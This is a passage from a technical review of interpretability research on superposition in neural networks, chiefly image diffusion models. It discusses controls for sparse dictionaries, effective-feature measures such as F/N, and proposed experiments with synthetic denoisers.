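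Chanin also trained four variants of one dictionary design, three times each, to test which measures could distinguish the variants. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences larger than the noise between training runs, and four of those simply measured reconstruction. A paper that compares similar dictionaries with one training run each may therefore be reporting differences caused by the random seed.

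A dictionary can also reach its final benchmark scores long before its elements settle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but for Gemma only 2% of the elements strictly matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

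### Which controls exist for image generators

Diffusion studies compare dictionaries with simpler alternatives. Surkov and colleagues compared them with neurons in SDXL Turbo, and *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* compared them with neurons in FLUX.1. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) generated images that strongly excite a chosen dictionary element and compared them with images made for the raw layer. Images generated for one element showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the real pictures that activated it shared only that diagonal layout. The visualisations stayed consistent across random seeds, but the seeds varied only the image generation, not the dictionary training.

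Yeung and colleagues come closest to a test without a dictionary. In their experiment with a changed category label, a classifier that used only the raw difference in activations identified the moment of the change 68% of the time, compared with 80% for their residual dictionary and 51% for the one modelled on *TIDE*. The residual dictionary therefore made the information easier to read, while the other lost some of it.

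Literature searches up to December 2026 found no random-weight, random-dictionary or seed test on a diffusion model, although a paper could report one in an appendix.

A random dictionary would be the easiest control to add. Running Xu and colleagues' text-query search over 18,432 random directions would show how much of the steering gain comes from selection alone. A control with random weights is harder to design because a generator with random weights can't produce a picture. Researchers could instead give it noised photographs, as *Revelio* did with a trained model. They would also have to decide whether to randomise the text encoder, since a trained one supplies structured information about the prompt even to a random network. The FLUX.1 activations come from the pure-noise step, so any structure in them must come from the prompt or the weights rather than an image.

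The table shows what each result would mean for a diffusion model. The test in the third row uses noise to check whether a few strong directions can explain the fit.

| Control | If the real dictionary does clearly better | If the two do about equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with random weights | Training produced some of the structure | The elements may only describe the images and prompts |
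| Dictionary with random directions | The score depends on learned directions | The score reflects the size of the dictionary and its trained parts |
| Bell-curve noise with the same mean and covariance | The activations contain sparse structure | A few high-variance directions may explain the fit |

Training the dictionary again with a second seed shows how many of its elements recur. If most do, the data and the training method largely determine them. If few do but the two dictionaries cover the same space, single elements are a poor unit for describing the layer, though edits made with them may still work.

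The random-weight control can also fail to detect real superposition. If photographs are sums of more components than a layer has dimensions, a random layer will carry them in overlapping directions, and a trained one may too. A tie between them would then show only that training didn't create the overlap. Conversely, the layer of width 4 with its four rotated features has no superposition but could pass all of these tests, because training produced sparse, reproducible directions there.

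## Counting features against dimensions in an image generator

A direct test of superposition compares the number of features in a layer with the layer's width. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), exact measurement is possible only in toy models, where researchers know the features.

Shi and colleagues call this comparison the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can read to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would show superposition. The result depends on the chosen list of features, type of decoder, accuracy and test inputs. For the two rare features that share one dimension in the toy model, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one, at any error tolerance below one half. A layer that scores below 1 on a list of animals could still hold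 many features that aren't animals. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no published packing degree for a trained network.

### Effective features

Without a list of features, the usual substitute is a dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use one to calculate a number of "effective features". They add up each element's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all elements, which gives the element's share pᵢ. Then they take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

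F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If 100 elements have equal shares, F is 100. If the shares are unequal, F is smaller than the number of elements. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition as F divided by the width N.

Suppose a layer of width 1,280 has a dictionary of 5,000 elements, of which 100 carry 90% of the activation and the other 4,900 carry 10%. If the shares are equal within each group, each strong element has a share of 0.009 and each weak one about 0.00002. The entropy is 0.9 × 4.71 + 0.1 × 10.80 = 5.32, so F = e^5.32 ≈ 204 and F/N = 204/1,280 ≈ 0.16. Counting all 5,000 elements equally would give 3.9 per dimension.

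Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and they define superposition as a ratio above 1. The ratio can be below 1 even when features outnumber dimensions. In the example, each of the 4,900 weak elements might match a real but rare feature. A layer of width 1,280 can hold 5,000 features only if their directions overlap, even if the rare ones have little activation. A ratio of 0.16 is therefore compatible with heavy superposition. The measure gives the least weight to rare features, which are most likely to share dimensions.

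The ratio can also be too high. Twelve equally active elements covering the hue circle would give an F/N of 6 for a single two-dimensional quantity.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features into 5 neurons, with features ranging from almost always active to almost never. They calculated the ratio from each model's own weights and again from a 40-element dictionary trained on its activations. The two sets of ratios had a correlation of 0.94. This shows that the dictionary ranks the models correctly, but its absolute values could still be wrong. The toy features were also built to be independent, so this test can't show how the measure behaves when a dictionary splits up a continuous quantity.

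They found a negative case in small transformers that sort or reverse short sequences. These tasks keep their features active on every input, which should rule out superposition. As the team reduced the models' dimensions, F/N rose towards 1 and stopped there, and reducing them further made the models fail.

### How the dictionary changes the result

F depends on the dictionary's size and the strength of its sparsity penalty. Bereska and colleagues varied both on a network with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that width. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to feature splitting. They advise comparing networks only when they are measured with the same settings.

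For the language model Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 dimensions, the paper uses ready-made dictionaries. It gives F for one early MLP as 5,600 in the text and about 10,000 in a figure, or about 11 and 20 times the number of dimensions. Both ratios are far above 1, but ready-made dictionaries don't show whether F would level off as dictionary size increases.

The published dictionaries for FLUX.1 show how much could depend on this choice. F can't exceed the number of live elements, which limits F/N to less than 0.33 for the ordinary dictionaries of layer 18 but allows values of 14 or more for the whitened one. F/N for the same layer could therefore be below or above 1, depending on the dictionary.

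Bereska and colleagues tested whether superposition makes image classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a network. If it does, training on such images should reduce F. In small networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing, this training as much as doubled F when there were two categories and cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. In ResNet-18, trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. These changes are relative to the same network without adversarial training, so the results don't show whether any of the classifiers had more effective features than dimensions. Bereska and colleagues list applying the measure to diffusion models as future work.

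### Two networks with the same features

Superposition can also make two networks with the same features look different. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that represent the same n features in m dimensions, along unrelated directions. Standard similarity measures compare activations, and score such a pair at about m/(m + n) instead of 1. Two networks of width 768 that shared all 5,000 of their features would score only about 0.13. In simulations, a pair with identical features could even score lower than a pair that shared only some features but compressed them less. If superposition is why networks look different, comparing their features instead of their activations should make them look more alike.

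Liu and colleagues tested this on the image networks DINO and CLIP, using the class token and the ImageNet validation images. For each pair of networks, they trained a TopK dictionary with shared elements, two per dimension. They then used linear regression to predict one network's activations, either from the other network's activations or from that other network's dictionary code. The code gave better predictions for most pairs and layers, as superposition implies.

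This result counts against the simple alternative that both networks store the same features along independent directions, with no more features than dimensions. In that case the raw activations would already predict perfectly, and the code could not improve on them. But the code is a nonlinear function of the activations with twice as many entries, so it could also predict better if the two networks were related nonlinearly for some other reason. The training loss also rewarded each network's code for reconstructing the other network's activations, which is close to what the test measures. A random nonlinear expansion of the same size would be a good control. Liu and colleagues describe their result as consistent with superposition, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

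### Why more labels than dimensions can prove nothing

A researcher with thousands of labelled images could try to count features by training one linear readout per label. If 5,000 readouts worked on a layer of width 1,280, the layer would seem to hold 5,000 features.

If a layer of width 2 stores only an object's horizontal position x and vertical position y, linear readouts can also return x + y, x − y, 2x + y and any other linear combination without error. A researcher could name thousands of these combinations, but the layer would still hold only two features.

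Each linear readout is a weighted sum of the same N activations, plus a constant. If more than N readouts are perfect, some of the labels must be redundant, meaning that they are weighted sums of other labels, plus a constant.

Garg and colleagues use a more general form of this argument, based on a table in which row i and column j hold the reading of feature i when only feature j is present at strength 1. Perfect readings would give 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Such a table with n rows has rank n, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. But each entry is the dot product of two vectors of length N, so the rank can't exceed N. When n is larger than N, some of the zeros must become nonzero, so independent features in superposition have to interfere.

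For uncorrelated labels, the shares of variance explained by the best linear readouts add up to at most the width, N. With 5,000 such labels and a width of 1,280, the average share is at most 25.6%. The two features in one dimension reach this limit, at 50% each.

Rare features can be easy to detect despite this limit. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 features are present at a time, each at strength 1 along a random direction. The typical interference is √(10/1,280) = 0.09, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always separates present features from absent ones. The linear readout explains little variance because a feature present in 0.2% of cases has a variance of only 0.002, while the squared interference is about 0.008. It would therefore be good evidence of superposition if thresholds worked for more than N uncorrelated labels while linear readouts stayed below the limit.

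Even uncorrelated labels can give a misleading count of features if they never occur together. Peebles and Xie's smallest transformer has a width of 384 and generates images from 1,000 ImageNet categories. With one category per picture, the labels are almost uncorrelated. But if a layer placed the categories around a circle, a straight line could separate each one from all the others, though by a tiny margin. Two dimensions would then be enough to represent all the categories, and one could equally describe the layer as having a single quantity with 1,000 values.

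The labels must therefore also occur in varied combinations. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a result of this kind for activations that are exact sums of at most K directions from a list. If every combination of K features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary describes the activations as efficiently, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many elements on some inputs. They give the example of someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. If the two always appear together, one word for both is enough and nothing distinguishes tree from sidewalk. If the tree can also appear alone, it is better to have a separate word for each.

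The theory also predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features that smaller ones found. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 elements had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. This supports the idea of a definite list of features more than earlier results on feature splitting did. The theory assumes superposition, meaning that features outnumber dimensions. The result doesn't establish this, because the matched 70% is only about 2,900 features and text embeddings often have thousands of dimensions.

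*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) describes neurons that respond to several attributes as proof of superposition, but it doesn't compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. The study showed CLIP 500 synthetic images of coloured shapes and found such neurons, including one that responds to circles, squares and pink. There were only 16 attributes (five shapes, six colours and five positions), and each layer studied had 1,024 neurons. A layer that size could give every attribute its own perpendicular direction and still have these neurons, as in the example of fur and wheels.

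### A small denoiser with known factors

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no study that counts independent features against width in a diffusion model. The experiments in the rest of this section are therefore proposals, with related work noted for each.

The most direct experiment would train a small denoiser on synthetic scenes made from a known list of factors. Each scene could be 32 × 32 pixels, with 256 small patterns that each appear independently. An image of 1,024 pixels has room for 256 mutually orthogonal patterns, so any overlap between factors would have to arise inside the network.

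All information about the scene would pass through one layer of width 64. The network could have no shortcut around that layer, because a U-Net's shortcuts would let factors bypass it. Transformers raise a similar problem, since they can spread a scene's factors over hundreds of tokens. A layer of 64 numbers can't carry the independent noise on 1,024 pixels, so the network would predict the clean image instead. The noise then follows from the mixing formula:

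noise = (x − √a · image) / √(1 − a).

The experimenter would count how many of the 256 factors the denoiser restores correctly at a fixed, moderate noise level. They would count in the output because an outside observer could detect rare factors even in a random projection into 64 dimensions. A factor that reappears correctly in the denoised picture must have passed through the layer, and later layers must have used it.

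The main variable would be how often each factor occurs. The table shows the predictions of superposition and two rival hypotheses. Under the first rival, the layer keeps only as many factors as it has dimensions. Under the second, it uses a dense nonlinear code, in which the precise values of the 64 numbers together encode all the factors.

| How often each factor is present | Factors per scene | Restored under superposition | Restored if the layer keeps one factor per dimension | Restored under a dense code |
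|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 128 | about 64 or fewer | about 64 | up to 256 |
| 5% | 13 | probably between 64 and 256 | about 64 | up to 256 |
| 0.5% | 1.3 | nearly all 256 | about 64 | up to 256 |

The first rival explanation predicts the same count at every frequency, while superposition predicts that the count depends strongly on how rare the features are. The 5% row is uncertain because k·ln(n/k) is about 38 there, which is close to 64, and the critical width in the toy model is known only up to a constant.

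Two checks would identify a dense code. The first is to add slight random noise to the 64 numbers, which would destroy a code that relies on many decimal places. The second is to compare pairs of scenes that differ in one factor, much as Klotz and colleagues did with synthetic birds, and see whether the factor always shifts the activations in the same direction. If it does, the linear hypothesis holds for that factor.

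The experiment would also provide a fair test of dictionaries, since the directions would be known from these pairs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a more realistic list of factors. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The features form a hierarchy and vary widely in frequency. But the activation vectors are artificial, so the arrangement of directions doesn't come from a trained network.

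The closest existing experiment on a diffusion model is much smaller. Liang, Fiete and Liu (*Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, 2024) trained a small U-Net to draw one blurred spot on a 32 × 32 grid, given its horizontal and vertical position. With enough training, one layer's activations formed an ordered two-dimensional sheet. The model learned the two positions at linked rates, even when the data covered one much more finely than the other. Two factors are too few to test superposition, but the study shows that researchers can follow known factors inside a denoiser.

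### Changing the width

Elhage and colleagues suggest training models of different sizes to estimate how important and how rare a real model's features are. The same method could test for superposition in the synthetic experiment by varying the layer width from 16 to 512 while keeping the same 256 factors. Under superposition, narrow layers would restore more factors than they have dimensions, and the overlaps between factors would largely disappear once the width reached 256. Without superposition, the number of restored factors would follow the width up to 256.

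*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) shows how a layer behaves without superposition, using purely linear denoisers trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. Some had a middle layer of width 10 or 100, and others had no narrow layer. The narrow models kept the directions in which the images vary most, which carry broad shapes and main colours, and lost fine details and sharp edges. The linear version of the toy model behaved the same way.

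For full-size generators, the loss at each width m would be hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 toy-model argument that the loss falls as 1/m under strong superposition, and measurements on language models that come close to this rate. But a layer that drops its weakest features can produce the same curve. If the variance of the i-th feature falls as 1/i², dropping all features after the m-th leaves an error of about 1/m.

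The kinds of mistakes would be more informative. A narrow generator that drops features should consistently fail to draw the same rare objects, whereas one with superposition should draw many of them but sometimes confuse them with unrelated things. The models should also have the same number of blocks, unlike Peebles and Xie's, whose larger transformers are both wider and deeper.

### Predicting which features will interfere

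Superposition predicts errors for particular combinations of features, and researchers could test this without counting all the features. If feature j is present at strength s, it should change the reading of feature i by s times the dot product of the direction used to read i and the direction that represents j.

Garg and colleagues explain why the direction used to read a feature must be distinguished from the direction that represents it. In one of their examples, the directions that represent "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, yet both features can be read perfectly because the direction used to read each one is perpendicular to the direction that represents the other. The cosine between two decoder directions in a dictionary may therefore be a poor predictor of interference.

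In the synthetic denoiser, the experimenter would rank pairs of factors by predicted interference, put both factors of a pair in one scene, and record any missing pattern or unintended third pattern. The pentagon arrangement in the toy model produces such errors. Errors should rise with predicted interference if the layer uses superposition, but should not depend on which factors occur together if the layer has a rotated basis.

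Another possible explanation is that the network confuses patterns that look alike. Retraining the denoiser from a different random initialization would distinguish this from interference. Confusions caused by similar appearance should recur in the same pairs, but interference should affect new pairs because the network would probably arrange its directions differently.

Aravindan and colleagues ran a related test on CLIP. Pairs of attributes that shared more neurons had closer image embeddings and more misclassifications, but the correlation was weak. Attributes can also share neurons without superposition. Similar attributes may be both harder to separate and more likely to share neurons, so the test doesn't distinguish the effects of interference from those of similarity.

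For a full-size generator, each pair would be two dictionary elements with unrelated labels, such as a type of hat and a type of boat, and the prompts would name both. The test would need many pairs and several starting noises per prompt, since generators often leave out one of two objects for other reasons.

### F/N with controls

Calculating F for published diffusion dictionaries would take little compute, because it requires only each element's average activation. The result would be hard to interpret without controls, so the same procedure should also be run on a generator with random weights and on matching Gaussian noise. Each dictionary should be trained at several sizes.

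If the trained generator uses superposition, its F/N should exceed 1, level off as the dictionary grows, and be clearly higher than F/N for the noise. If the dictionary elements only divide up a few continuous quantities, F should keep growing with the dictionary. If they only reflect the photographs, F/N should be similar for the trained and random generators.

A trained generator might also have fewer effective features than a random one. When Bereska and colleagues trained a small network on modular arithmetic, F fell sharply as the network stopped memorising answers and began to generalise. A low ratio in a trained generator could therefore mean that training had concentrated the activity in fewer elements, and thousands of rare features could still share the remaining dimensions.
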